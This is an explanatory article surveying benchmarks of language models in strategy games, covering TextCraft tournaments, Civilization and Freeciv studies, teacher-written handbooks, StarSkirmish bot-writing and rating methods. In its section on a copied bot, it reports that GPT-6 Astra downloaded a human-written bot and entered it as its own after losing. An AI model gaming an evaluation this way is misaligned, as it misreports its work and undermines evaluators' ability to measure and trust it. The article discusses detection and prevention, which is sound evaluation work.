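*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Its agents played Chinese chess endgames either with an updated view of the board and commands for querying it, or with neither. Chinese chess has no hidden information, so this tested how well the agents could keep track of the pieces themselves. Without these aids, Gemini won 20.0% of its games on a selected set of positions and GPT-5.5 won 9.5%. But the two versions also had different prompts. When the researchers repeated the test with matching rules and a correct indicator for check, Gemini won 41.7% and GPT-5.5 won 38.1% without the aids, close to the 48.3% and 39.7% they won with them. Most of the apparent effect of the restricted view had evidently come from something else.

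A fog comparison in StarCraft would face similar problems. The prompt, the map and the opponent's own vision would all have to stay the same. Removing the fog also means the player no longer needs scouts, and it makes the observation longer because it now includes every enemy unit. A longer observation takes more time to process, so if the game runs in real time, the model might also respond later.

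## Planning over a whole match

A task has a long horizon when the effects of a decision appear many decisions later. In StarCraft II, a player who builds a second base has fewer soldiers at first but more income later. By the time the extra income makes a difference, the player may have given hundreds of other orders, any of which could also explain a win or a defeat.

The prices in TextCraft, the text game of Artiles and colleagues, make the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose a player has used up the minerals at home and wants to mine two neighbouring deposits of 600 each, as on one of the game's maps. A new command centre costs 400 and takes 20 ticks to build, and each deposit needs an extractor, which costs 100. The expansion therefore costs 600, the price of ten marauders, the game's long-range infantry. If the workers then bring in 20 resources per tick (an assumed rate), the player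 compares as follows with one who bought the marauders:

| Ticks after paying | Difference in resources | In marauders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | −600 | 10 behind |
| 35 | −300 | 5 behind |
| 50 | 0 | Even |
| 65 | +300 | 5 ahead |
| 80 | +600 | 10 ahead |

Expanding doubles the player's money in 80 ticks but leaves it weaker for the first 50. Suppose the player would win 50% of its matches without expanding, and 80% of those in which it expands and survives the weak period. Expanding is then worthwhile only if the chance of surviving is above 62.5% (0.5/0.8). With only one deposit in reach, expanding would cost 500 and return 600, so the player would take a similar risk for a profit of 100, which is less than the price of two marauders.

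A player who expands and is defeated at tick 30 may have had a 90% chance of surviving and been unlucky, so the defeat doesn't prove that expanding was a mistake. *GraphHCA* (2026) defines the credit assignment problem as attributing a final result to the individual decisions behind it. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from cause.

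### Nine hundred games in TextCraft

A TextCraft player starts with 200 resources and two workers and wins by destroying every enemy command centre. Both sides submit their orders for each tick at the same time, so neither can see the other's move first. Marauders deal 40% extra damage to soldiers, soldiers deal 30% extra to strikers, and strikers deal 20% extra to marauders. Strikers are fast but have to get close to attack. Units firing from high ground deal 25% extra damage. A match is a draw after 250 ticks, but the average game lasted about 112.

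Eighteen models played 900 games, with the clock paused while they generated their responses. In each of ten rounds, Artiles and colleagues paired models with similar records. Each pair played ten games, two on each of five maps, swapping sides for the second. The ratings in the table account for the strength of each model's opponents, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model.

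| Model | Wins out of 100 | Rating | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 797 | $6.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82 | 518 | $6.93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76 | 425 | $3.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 66 | 311 | $1.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 116 | $3.63 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48 | 85 | $3.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 50 | 54 | $1.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 14 | $4.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 | −51 | $3.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | −59 | $1.04 |
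| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 48 | −95 | $2.13 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 46 | −126 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | −141 | $2.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41 | −224 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | −257 | $1.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | −278 | $0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | −363 | $0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | −725 | $0.46 |

Sonnet won more games than Sol but has a lower rating because it faced weaker opponents. Price didn't reliably predict performance in the middle of the table. Kimi K3 cost about 21 times as much per game as GLM 5.3 Flash, but they split their ten games evenly. Giving more orders didn't guarantee a high place either. Grok gave the most valid orders, with 4.2 per tick compared with Astra's 2.6, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 3.1 but came second to last.

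Astra also led Swerdlow's Brood War league, where the game kept running, so its lead doesn't depend on having unlimited time.

### More reasoning, but not more notes

Before the tournament, each of the 18 models played itself at different reasoning levels in ten-game matches, with ties going to the lower level. The highest level won for 14 models. If the levels were equally good, the highest would win a match only about 38% of the time, so this is strong evidence that reasoning generally helps when it uses no game time. Three of the other four models tied 5–5, and Haiku won 6–4 without reasoning.

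A private notebook of up to 2,000 characters did much worse. It beat the version without notes for only three models, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash, which each won seven games out of ten. Luck alone would give about three of 18 models at least seven wins, so notes may not have helped even these three.

This is odd, because a notebook seems well suited to long plans. The models' prompts averaged only about 6,200 tokens, which suggests that they contained the rules and the current observation but little of the model's earlier reasoning. Without notes, a model would have had to work out its plan again each tick. That may be easier than it sounds, since a model could infer most of its plan from a half-built barracks and a group of marching soldiers. An old note might also keep a model following a plan that no longer fits. RTSGameBench's memory seemed to help its agent, but that memory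 records events the agent can no longer see.

### Ten ways a match can unfold

Artiles and colleagues recorded each game once from each player's side and had a clustering program sort the 1,800 records into ten groups. The program compared mining, production, army make-up, fighting and position over time. It didn't use the model's name or the game's result.

| Behaviour profile | Records | Win rate |
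|---|---|---|
| Order errors and a delayed army | 97 | 2% |
| Early mining collapse | 231 | 5% |
| Expansion with falling income | 161 | 11% |
| Striker-heavy army in decline | 192 | 3% |
| Soldiers lost as fast as they arrive | 184 | 17% |
| Investment in technology | 53 | 49% |
| Expansion with a lasting army | 284 | 96% |
| Steady build-up of soldiers | 194 | 90% |
| Gradual build-up of a mixed army | 169 | 77% |
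| Marauder-led opening | 235 | 96% |

The profiles describe whole games, including how they ended, not strategies that a model chose at the start. A model that imitates a profile therefore won't necessarily win 96% of its games.

The two expansion profiles are the most useful for judging plans. Expanding evidently worked for players who could still defend themselves. In both groups, about nine players in ten had two extractors at once, and mining fell to about 5 resources per tick by ticks 61 to 80. At that point, the successful group had armies worth 222 resources on average, compared with 85 in the other group. Winning fights caused some of this gap, but the successful group already had the larger army twenty ticks earlier, by 185 to 133.

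### Does one winning plan show foresight?

Of Astra's 100 games, 93 fit the marauder-led profile, and it won all 93. It built marauders early and kept them on the enemy's half of the map. Its four defeats had a similar opening.

Fable won three of those four. In one, it saw a marauder at tick 37, ordered a striker at tick 38 and pulled its soldiers back from a fight they were likely to lose. It had seven strikers by tick 58, and Astra's last marauders died by tick 75. In another, Astra switched to soldiers, and Fable responded by ordering marauders to counter them. But Fable also built strikers in six games that it lost to this opening, so building them didn't guarantee a win. Gemini 3.7 Flash won the fourth game with its own marauders, which fired from high ground at one target at a time.

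Astra deserves some credit for foresight, because it had no strategic advice in the prompt and no memory of earlier games, and so had to work out a good opening from the rules each time. But early pressure can also end a match before anyone's long-term investments bring any benefit, so a player that always attacks early rarely has to decide whether a loss now is worth a gain eighty ticks later.

Astra won only three of the seven games that fell outside its usual profile. This sample is biased against Astra, since some of those games fell outside the profile because the opening had failed. Fable's play was more varied, with 80 of its 82 wins spread over four profiles. More varied play is not necessarily stronger, though, as Fable lost seven of its ten games against Astra.

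Some games reward one plan. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci found that a race to build nuclear weapons decided 78% of matches under the later versions of the rules. To test foresight better, researchers could change the prices or unit strengths until the usual plan stops working, then see whether the model finds a slower one. TextCraft's current release rebalances the units and lets command centres fire on attackers, which might make early attacks harder, but the tournament used the old rules.

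### An agreement that lost matches

In TextCraft's two-against-two matches, allies run separate economies and can exchange messages. Artiles and colleagues had each pair of models play 24 games with chat against the same pair without it. The side with chat won 15 games and lost 8 for Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 12 and lost 12 for Haiku and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and won 6 and lost 18 for Astra and Fable, the strongest pair.

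Astra and Fable agreed to save for extra command centres in 15 of their 24 games, but finished only one across all of them. In 22 games, they had produced less military than the silent pair by tick 50. They went through the weak period that comes with expanding but didn't get the income that was supposed to follow. The plan was also expensive because workers can't deliver minerals to an ally's command centre, so each player needed its own.

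On a map called King of the Hill, the pair made this agreement in all eight games and lost all eight. The researchers replayed three of those games from the same starting conditions and changed only the chat. Whenever one player proposed the expansion, the researchers edited the ally's reply to object to it. With 16 messages changed, the pair won all three games. By tick 50 it had produced units worth 547 resources, up from an average of 320, and had half as much in unspent savings as before.

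This is good evidence that the savings plan caused those losses, but weaker evidence that agreeing was the problem, because the edits also gave the players sound advice from people who knew how the earlier games had ended. The result also casts some doubt on Astra's foresight, since it nearly always attacked early when it played alone, but a conversation with an ally could lead it into a much slower plan that failed.

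### Replaying a decision

Most matches offer no such clear suspect. The Red Alert benchmark in *From Winning to Understanding* records income, spending, losses and visibility throughout a match, which can show when a player began to fall behind but not which decision was responsible. To find that out, researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on:

credit = average result after the decision − average result after the alternative

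Averaging over many replays reduces the effect of luck. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, built software that does this for Freeciv, a free turn-based game modelled on Civilization. The software saves a position, has the game's built-in AI play it to the end several times, and uses the average final score as the position's value.

They found that in 26% of the pairs of positions they compared, the one with the higher current score led to the worse final result, which they call a scoreboard trap. The rate was 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last tenth. Similarly, the player in the expansion example would look worse on a scoreboard for 50 ticks.

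Liu and colleagues asked five leading models which of two positions would turn out better. Some pairs were traps, in which the position with the higher score turned out worse. The models got only 26% to 34% of the traps right, compared with 50% for guessing, and Astra was the best of the five. They got roughly 80% of the other pairs right, so they seem to have mostly favoured whoever was already ahead. Warning them that scores can mislead hardly helped. If 26% of pairs are traps, their overall accuracy is between 64% and 70%, which is worse than always picking the higher score (74%).

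A much smaller model trained on replay results got 77.5% of the traps right. Liu and colleagues then used its judgments to assign credit when training a Freeciv player. In a training phase that began with 80 turns left, this raised the player's final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for training on the final result alone. The benefit almost disappeared over the full 120 turns, where the best player trained with those judgments scored 23.4 and the one trained only on final results scored 23.2. The replays also measure how good a position is for the built-in AI, which may differ from how good it is for a language model.

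Prompting helped less than training. The planning method from *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for the same game, raised the untrained model's score from 7.4 to 13.2 points in this test, even though the game rejected 42% of its decisions.

### Three hundred turns of Civilization

Games of Civilization VI can last more than 300 turns, and nothing happens while a player thinks. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) ran 23 full games with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The models won three of them. Twenty-three games are too few to rank the models, but the logs show what went wrong.

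A person playing Civilization sees rivals' progress on the screen without trying, but in this harness the model sees only what it asks for. Its instructions recommended checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model didn't check during those turns. In the other twelve, it checked and still lost, so noticing the danger that late was often not enough.

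*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a defeat that took much longer to develop. The agent had strong trade and alliances and was close to a diplomatic victory, but for about a hundred turns it did not notice French culture spreading through the map's cities. By then it had no peaceful way to stop France. It destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons but still lost.

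The models in Andrews and colleagues' games also often failed to carry out their own plans. Each turn they wrote down what they meant to do next, such as founding a second city. They carried out 41% of these plans within five turns, 58% within ten and 63% within twenty, with partly completed plans counted as half. The figure rises little after ten turns, so the models seem to have dropped most of the remaining plans rather than postponed them. Dropping a plan can be sensible when the situation changes, but the score doesn't distinguish this from forgetting.

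*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same name, gave language models a smaller job in Civilization V, setting the overall strategy for the built-in AI to carry out. Over 307 games, the best models were about level with the game's own rule-based strategy module, and none consistently beat it. Every language model did clearly better than a control player with neutral settings and random choices of technology and policy, so the models' decisions did contribute something.

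Because a whole game yields only one winner, Chen and colleagues also trained a program to estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn. Most language models changed their main goal between two and six times a game, usually when their chances were already low. Changing goals this late isn't necessarily a mistake, since a winning player has little reason to change. But it fits the Civilization VI games, in which models often detected a threat late or not at all.

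### Failures that don't need a clock

Some of these failures also appear in games that keep running while the model thinks:

| Failure | With unlimited time | With the game running |
|---|---|---|
| Investing without enough of an army | Astra and Fable's team games in TextCraft | Fable's advanced buildings in Brood War, which Opus overran |
| Not checking what is happening | Missed warnings in Civilization VI | Grok's long silences in Brood War |
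| Giving orders the game rejects | Haiku in TextCraft, prompted agents in Freeciv | Failed tool calls in STAR |

Slow answers can't fully explain these failures, since models make the same mistakes without a time limit. Delay may still make the mistakes more common or more damaging.

The preference for whoever is ahead might belong in the table too, but nobody seems to have tested it with replays in a real-time game. Some of the Civilization failures may also be less common in newer models. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely beat that long turn-based card game months earlier. They now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest.

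## Advice and bot programs prepared before the match

Thinking before a match uses no game time. A player who already knows an opening doesn't have to work it out while the enemy approaches. Researchers have tried two ways of giving language models this advantage. A strong model can write advice for a faster or weaker model to read as it plays, or a model can write a program that plays the whole match without further help from the model.

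### Handbooks in TextCraft

Artiles and colleagues tested written advice on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which had finished 18th and 14th out of 18 in the TextCraft tournament. Each played 48 training games on one map against four scripted opponents. After every four games, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the teacher, read the records of all the student's games so far and wrote a handbook of at most eight skills and 8,000 characters. The student received the handbook in its prompt from then on, but the student model itself was not changed.

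Sol wrote each handbook from scratch, without seeing the previous one or knowing the order of the games. In an earlier trial, a teacher that revised its own handbook focused on the latest games, and Haiku's wins against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 14 out of 20 to 10 before recovering. With a teacher that started afresh, Haiku's wins rose from 15 to 18. Each method had only one run, so this is weak evidence that starting afresh is better.

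Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against the newer Claude Sonnet 5. With handbooks, and with Sonnet reasoning at high effort, Haiku won this many games out of 20:

| Training games behind the handbook | Haiku without reasoning | Haiku with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 |
| 36 | 7 | 13 |
| 48 | 11 | 10 |

With the last handbook, Haiku won 55% of its games without any reasoning during the match. Artiles and colleagues note that switching reasoning on made almost no difference with that handbook. Over all four handbooks, though, reasoning added 11 wins in 80 games. Chance alone would produce a gap that large slightly less than one time in ten. The advice probably replaced some of the thinking Haiku would otherwise do during the match, but perhaps not all of it. TextCraft pauses until its players respond, so Haiku gained nothing by answering sooner, as it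 might have in a game that kept running.

Luna's win rate also rose, from 15% to between 55% and 75% against Sonnet, and from zero to 60% against Sol, the model that had written Luna's handbook.

### Why the rules weren't enough

Sol might simply have known how to play TextCraft well, in which case the training games were unnecessary. To check, Artiles and colleagues had it write a handbook from the rules alone. Haiku won none of its ten games against Sonnet with this version. With seven handbooks based on training games, it won 35 of 70. Three of the seven came from new training runs with GPT-6 Astra as the teacher, and all seven recommended nearly the same plan. (The handbook behind the 55% result won only 3 of 10 games here, so that figure is a rough one.)

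The handbooks differ in how specific they are. After reading the training games, Sol advised Haiku to start a barracks around ticks 17 to 21 and warned that "starts around 29–51 repeatedly failed". Nobody could learn these timings from the rules. The rules-only handbook recommends a mixed army and a second barracks "only if income can feed both", which is sensible but leaves Haiku to judge when income is high enough. One of its eight skills covers orbital strikes, a late-game weapon.

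Artiles and colleagues conclude that weak models do better with a specific plan than with broad advice. The experiment can't quite show this, because the successful handbooks were both more specific and better informed. They also addressed Haiku's weaknesses. For example, one skill is a checklist for avoiding invalid orders, which had been common in Haiku's tournament games. A useful further test would have Sol write a rules-only handbook that commits to one exact plan.

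### Where the advice stopped working

Against Claude Opus 5 at high effort, Haiku won none of its 80 games with handbooks and Luna won two. Haiku used the same opening that had beaten Sonnet, but Opus countered it and Haiku could not respond effectively. Artiles and colleagues take this as evidence that written advice can give a weak model a plan, but not the ability to change the plan when it fails.

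Part of the ability to adapt can be written down in advance. Luna's handbook included advice to build strikers against marauders and marauders against soldiers, and Luna did build strikers against Opus's marauders. Opus won many of its games against Haiku with marauders, which Haiku also used, so Haiku may have lost because it controlled them less well. The results show that the handbooks weren't enough to beat Opus, but not that adaptation was the reason Opus won.

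Sonnet was a much easier target because it opened with soldiers in almost every game. A student that built marauders from the start had the right counter before it had seen anything. The handbook therefore succeeded partly because Sonnet was predictable.

The choice of training opponent also mattered a great deal. Artiles and colleagues trained Luna against each scripted opponent separately, then tested it on eight language models and five maps:

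| Training opponent | What Luna's handbook recommended | Wins out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive, which builds only soldiers | Marauders | 63 |
| All four in turn | Units chosen after scouting | 50 |
| Rush | A larger economy, with up to 24 workers | 44 |
| Economy, which builds only marauders | Strikers | 23 |

Luna's handbook looked excellent during training against the Economy opponent, when Luna won its last twenty games. It failed because language models seldom build only marauders. Training against the Rush opponent went wrong differently. Halfway through, the handbook was good enough for 63 wins. But because Luna was winning every training game, its teacher let the recommended number of workers drift up from about eight to more than twenty.

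### A slow teacher for a fast player

TextCraft's students learned from complete games. In *The World Won't Wait*, the teacher could also go back to a bad moment and try something else. The method, called Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI), pairs Jev, the half-second decision model, with GPT-6.1-sol, which did better than Jev with the games paused and far worse with them running. Each game has ten tasks for learning, ten for validation and ten for the final test. A round of teaching goes as follows:

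1. Jev plays the learning tasks on the live clock, while the harness records each observation, each choice and the moment it took effect.
2. GPT-6.1-sol returns to saved positions from those games and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed.
3. It drafts instructions, Jev tries them at its real speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
4. Jev plays the validation tasks with the finished instructions, which replace the old ones only if they raise its average score.

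The lessons are short rules that apply to many positions, such as releasing the jump button in Mario before jumping again, or keeping an escape route in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev receives them with its usual prompt and never queries the teacher while it plays.

After two rounds, Jev's average test score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19 out of 100:

| Game | Validation, no new advice | Validation, round 1 | Validation, round 2 | Test, no new advice | Test, adopted advice |
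|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 31.2 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| Snake | 16.6 | 17.7 | 27.2 | 15.0 | 26.6 |
| Tetris | 16.5 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Obstacle running | 3.7 | 47.0 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 24.9 |
| River shooter | 20.4 | 24.6 | 27.7 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| Flappy Bird-style | 10.0 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 7.1 | 16.0 |

Jev kept the first round's instructions for Mario and the obstacle runner because the second round's failed validation. Both rejected versions also did slightly worse on the test tasks. The separate test is necessary because the winning instructions' validation score may be partly due to luck. In the obstacle runner, the score rose by 43 points on validation but only 14 on the test.

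With the instructions, Jev regained about 70% of the points it had lost to the running clock, though this may be partly because they improved its choices in general. Jev still scored far lower than its teacher had with unlimited time.

The average test score rose substantially only when both the teacher and the student practised. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote one round of instructions only from reading about Jev's failures, the score was 13.08, slightly below the starting point. Adding only the teacher's practice gave 14.14, adding only the student's gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. The versions didn't all get the same amount of practice, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice. In Snake, all three weaker versions cut Jev's validation score by about half or more, and the validation step rejected them.

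The validation check did not catch all harmful advice. For the obstacle runner, the instructions written without practice raised the validation score from 3.7 to 4.5, enough to be adopted, but then lowered the test score from 10.9 to 4.2. Ten tasks are too few to detect such a small improvement reliably. Requiring a larger gain would prevent some of these mistakes but would also reject some good advice.

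Three other methods of improving a model's instructions, adapted to the same games, reached between 13.22 and 16.59 at roughly the same cost, although they searched in different ways. TORSI cost $24.39 in total, about as much as having GPT-6.1-sol play 48 live tasks itself.

The instructions also helped models that hadn't taken part in the teaching. StartLux 4B's average score doubled, from 12.2 to 25.1, but most of the gain came from the obstacle runner. Over the other five games, its average rose from 14.3 to 17.2. The larger StartLux 27B had been much better than Jev at Tetris, and Jev's instructions lowered its Tetris score from 33.1 to 24.1.

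This kind of teaching would be harder in a strategy game. The teacher needs saved positions to practise from, and in StarCraft it would also need an opponent that reacts sensibly to each alternative. Advice can turn out very badly when practice opponents don't resemble the real ones, as TextCraft's Economy opponent shows.

### An hour to write a StarCraft bot

A model that writes a whole program before the match doesn't have to respond during it. LLM Skirmish tested models on the code they wrote for a version of Screeps, a strategy game that people play by writing JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.5 led the standings, winning 85 of 100 games. Kai McPheeters, who created LLM Skirmish, then applied the idea to Brood War in StarSkirmish.

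Each model in StarSkirmish gets one hour to write a bot in C++ that plays the Protoss faction against other Protoss bots on three two-player maps. It starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, and it has the source code of three demonstration bots and two libraries, one for simulating fights and one for analysing maps. It can compile its program, play practice games against opponents in several strength tiers, and read reports of those games. When the hour ends, the harness collects whatever is in the folder, so a model that breaks its code in the last minute has no working bot.

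The September and October 2026 versions differ in more than their entrants. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, describes the first and McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, the second:

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with five bots each | 10 | 9 |
| Coding agent | The same for every model | Each company's own |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest each model offers |
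| Opponents | Other models' bots, 9 human-written bots, 3 demonstration bots | 10 human-written bots, 3 demonstration bots |
| Games per bot | 366 | 234 |
| Leaders | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, about level | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Sol |

The September score starts from Elo ratings. The probability that a bot rated R beats one rated Rᵢ is

P(R, Rᵢ) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400))

G(R) is the average of this probability over the twelve human-written and demonstration bots. The score then stretches it so that the weakest demonstration bot gets 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, gets 100:

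Score = 100 · (G(R) − G(weakest)) / (G(Stardust) − G(weakest))

If the weakest bot's average were 0.1 and Stardust's 0.9 (invented figures), a model with an average of 0.5 would score 50.

In October, McPheeters replaced this with the plain win rate against a fixed list of opponents. Adding a new model no longer changes the other models' scores. The old and new scores aren't comparable. Opus's drop from a tie for first could come from the new coding agents, the higher reasoning effort or the change of opponents.

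Gemini 4 Argon, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored between 37 and 39 in October. A bot can score 23 by beating the three demonstration bots every time, even if it loses all its other games. If the three models' bots never lost to a demonstration bot, they won only 18% to 21% of their games against the human-written bots.

The best human-written bots remain far ahead. Astra's five bots won 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, about 19 of 270. An hour is very little time to write a StarCraft bot, but using three small maps and a single faction makes the task easier than an ordinary bot tournament. McPheeters plans versions with longer time limits.

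### Practising on the exam

McPheeters found that the number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest bots best predicted its score. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon started playing those seven early in the hour, when their own bots were still losing to them. Three of the weaker models rarely or never played them. Fable was the exception, scoring 37 even though it practised almost entirely against weaker bots.

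With nine models, this doesn't show that hard practice causes good scores. A model that writes better code may also be better at choosing what to practise on. To separate the effect of practice from the model's ability, McPheeters could assign practice opponents at random and compare several runs of the same model.

Those seven bots are among the thirteen opponents that determine the score. A model that practises against them may write a generally stronger bot, or just one that exploits their habits. In TextCraft and *The World Won't Wait*, the final tests used opponents or tasks that the student had not seen in training. StarSkirmish could do the same by keeping a few human-written bots out of the practice games.

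Luck also affects the scores. Argon's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus, so another five runs could easily change the order of the three models tied behind Sol.

### Orders in every frame

Brood War bots play frame by frame. StarSkirmish's limit of 60 minutes, or 86,400 frames, is equivalent to 24 frames a second, or about 42 milliseconds per frame. At 19 seconds per answer, a language model could make about 190 decisions in its hour of preparation. The program it writes can make 14,400 decisions in a ten-minute match, one per frame, so the model's latency no longer matters during the match.

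Prepared bots also make superhuman action rates possible again. A bot that gives one order per frame gives 1,440 a minute, more than five times AlphaStar's cap, and it can command many units in the same frame. StarSkirmish's rules set no limit on actions. *2017 Starcraft AI Competition* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017) lists the rules of a tournament for human-written bots, which also set no limit on actions. A bot did lose the game if it exceeded the limit on computation time.

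A cap on action rate would matter if these bots played people, because they could win through speed, as AlphaStar did in 2018. But in matches between bots, Astra's bots and Stardust can all act in every frame, so Stardust's advantage has to come from better code.

Artiles and colleagues object that having models write scripts tests coding and removes decision-making during the game. The model does stop making decisions once the match starts, but its program still chooses actions using rules the model wrote beforehand. If a bot switches to a different unit when it sees what the enemy is building, the model had to foresee that situation and write a rule for it. RTSGameBench's conditional orders require the same skill, but here the model must plan for a whole match. It can't step in if something happens that it didn't foresee.

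The scores support the view that StarSkirmish mostly measures programming. In October they correlated with results on olympiad problems in C++ and on unusual machine-learning tasks, but only weakly with a general index of model ability (a rank correlation of 0.26). However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranked near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, but near the bottom of StarSkirmish.

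### The copied bot

McPheeters also runs StarSkirmish as an ongoing competition that people can watch. On 2 October 2026, after doing poorly all day, Astra downloaded Stardust, a program Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and entered it in place of its own. McPheeters rolled back Astra's code to remove the copied parts and let Astra continue, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026).

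Reports disagree about how the repaired bot did. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), says McPheeters announced a few hours later that it could beat top bots. Slashdot quotes a post from that Sunday in which he asked whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and his update two hours later, "The answer was no." A bot that won even 1% of its games would almost never lose a thousand in a row, so the two updates are very unlikely to describe the same program against the same opponent.

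IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) mentions a debate over whether copying a bot was rule-breaking or resourcefulness. Models in StarSkirmish may reuse the demonstration bots' code, so not all copying is forbidden. But the benchmark is meant to measure how good a bot a model can write in an hour, and an entry that is really Stardust doesn't show that. If the instructions clearly stated which code is off limits, evaluators could at least tell whether a model had disobeyed them.

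Someone has to inspect the code or the record of what the model did to detect a copied bot, because a copy can't be detected from the win rate. Under the September formula, a perfect copy of Stardust would score about 100, which would look like a very large improvement in Astra's programming on the leaderboard.

In the October benchmark, McPheeters turned off the agents' web tools and gave them no other internet access. This stops them from downloading Stardust, but Stardust is also one of the practice opponents, so its files have to be kept where the agents can't read them. A public bot's code may also have been in a model's training data, and the model may be able to reproduce parts of it. Organisers can look for this by comparing each entry with known bots.

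An agent with a narrower interface has fewer ways to cheat. Artiles and colleagues checked TextCraft's tournament for cheating and found no rule violations and no wins that relied on a flaw in the engine, including in Astra's 100 games. In TextCraft, Astra could only send orders. It couldn't see the engine's code or download anything, so we can't infer from those games what it would have done with the access it had in StarSkirmish.

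## What a win rate shows about a model

GPT-6 Astra won 96% of its games in the TextCraft tournament and, at its highest reasoning effort, every match it played in Brood War Bench. But the bots it wrote for StarSkirmish won 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots. Both the tasks and the opponents differ across these results, and a win rate means little unless readers know which opponents the model played and how many times it played them.

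### Four kinds of opponent

| Opponent | What a win supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI | The model can beat a known script at a stated level | One trick may win every game |
| Other models | The model is stronger than these rivals | All of them may be weak |
| Human-written bots | The model reaches a fixed outside standard | Bots can act in every frame, so a live model may lose on speed |
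| People | The model can compete with players of a known rank | A few players may not be typical, and they need time to find weaknesses |

The built-in AI is convenient because any research group can set up the same opponent. But it has several styles of play, and an agent can have a high average win rate while doing badly against one of them. Wu and Hu spread their 40 games per level over five styles, including early rushes and air attacks. An agent that won every game against three styles and none against the other two would score 60%, the same as an agent that won 60% of its games against each style.

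A fixed level can also be too hard to separate the models. Six of the eight models in RTSGameBench won none of their 30 duels against the hard AI. Zero wins in 30 games is compatible with a true win rate as high as about 8%, by the 90% intervals Kim and colleagues use, so those six could differ quite a lot.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the built-in AI ranks agents in the same order as direct matches. They gave four harnesses the same model and had each pair play 20 duels. The two rankings matched, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is decent evidence that the two methods agree when ranking harnesses, but they didn't repeat the check with different models. First place isn't certain, because RTSGameAgent beat SwarmBrain in only 14 of 20 duels. The 90% interval for that win rate starts just above 50%, but a 95% interval would run from about 48% to 86%.

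Matches between models don't become too easy as models improve, but they measure only relative strength. If a stronger model joins the league, the other models' win rates fall even though they play no worse. McPheeters points out that a fixed list of human-written bots avoids this, so scores from different generations of models are easier to compare.

### From wins to ratings

When players haven't all met the same opponents, a rating can adjust for the difference. The Elo system does this with the formula behind StarSkirmish's September scores. The expected score of player A, rated R_A, against player B, rated R_B, is

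E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. In Kim and colleagues' duels, RTSGameAgent's rating was 66 points above SwarmBrain's, which predicts a win rate of 59%. It won 70% of their 20 games, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Elo changes both ratings after every match, so the order of the matches matters. Suppose two players start at 1,000 points, each wins one of two matches against the other, and a match can move a rating by at most 32 points. The winner of the first match rises to 1,016, then loses slightly more than 16 points in the second because it was the favourite. It ends about three points behind the other player, even though their records are the same. Counting recent games more heavily makes more sense for people, who improve over the years, than for a model that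 doesn't change during a tournament.

A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once. It gives each player i an ability aᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ)

It then finds the abilities that make the observed results most likely, regardless of the order of the games. If ratings are defined as 400 · log₁₀ aᵢ, the win-probability curve is the same as Elo's.

Artiles and colleagues rated the TextCraft models this way. They added an imaginary result, worth a hundredth of a game, to every pair because an undefeated player would otherwise get an infinite rating. They also resampled the games 10,000 times to estimate how much luck could have moved each rating. Astra's 95% interval runs from 681 to 1,053 and Claude Fable's from 413 to 674, so first place is clear. The intervals of the models in fifth to eighth place all overlap.

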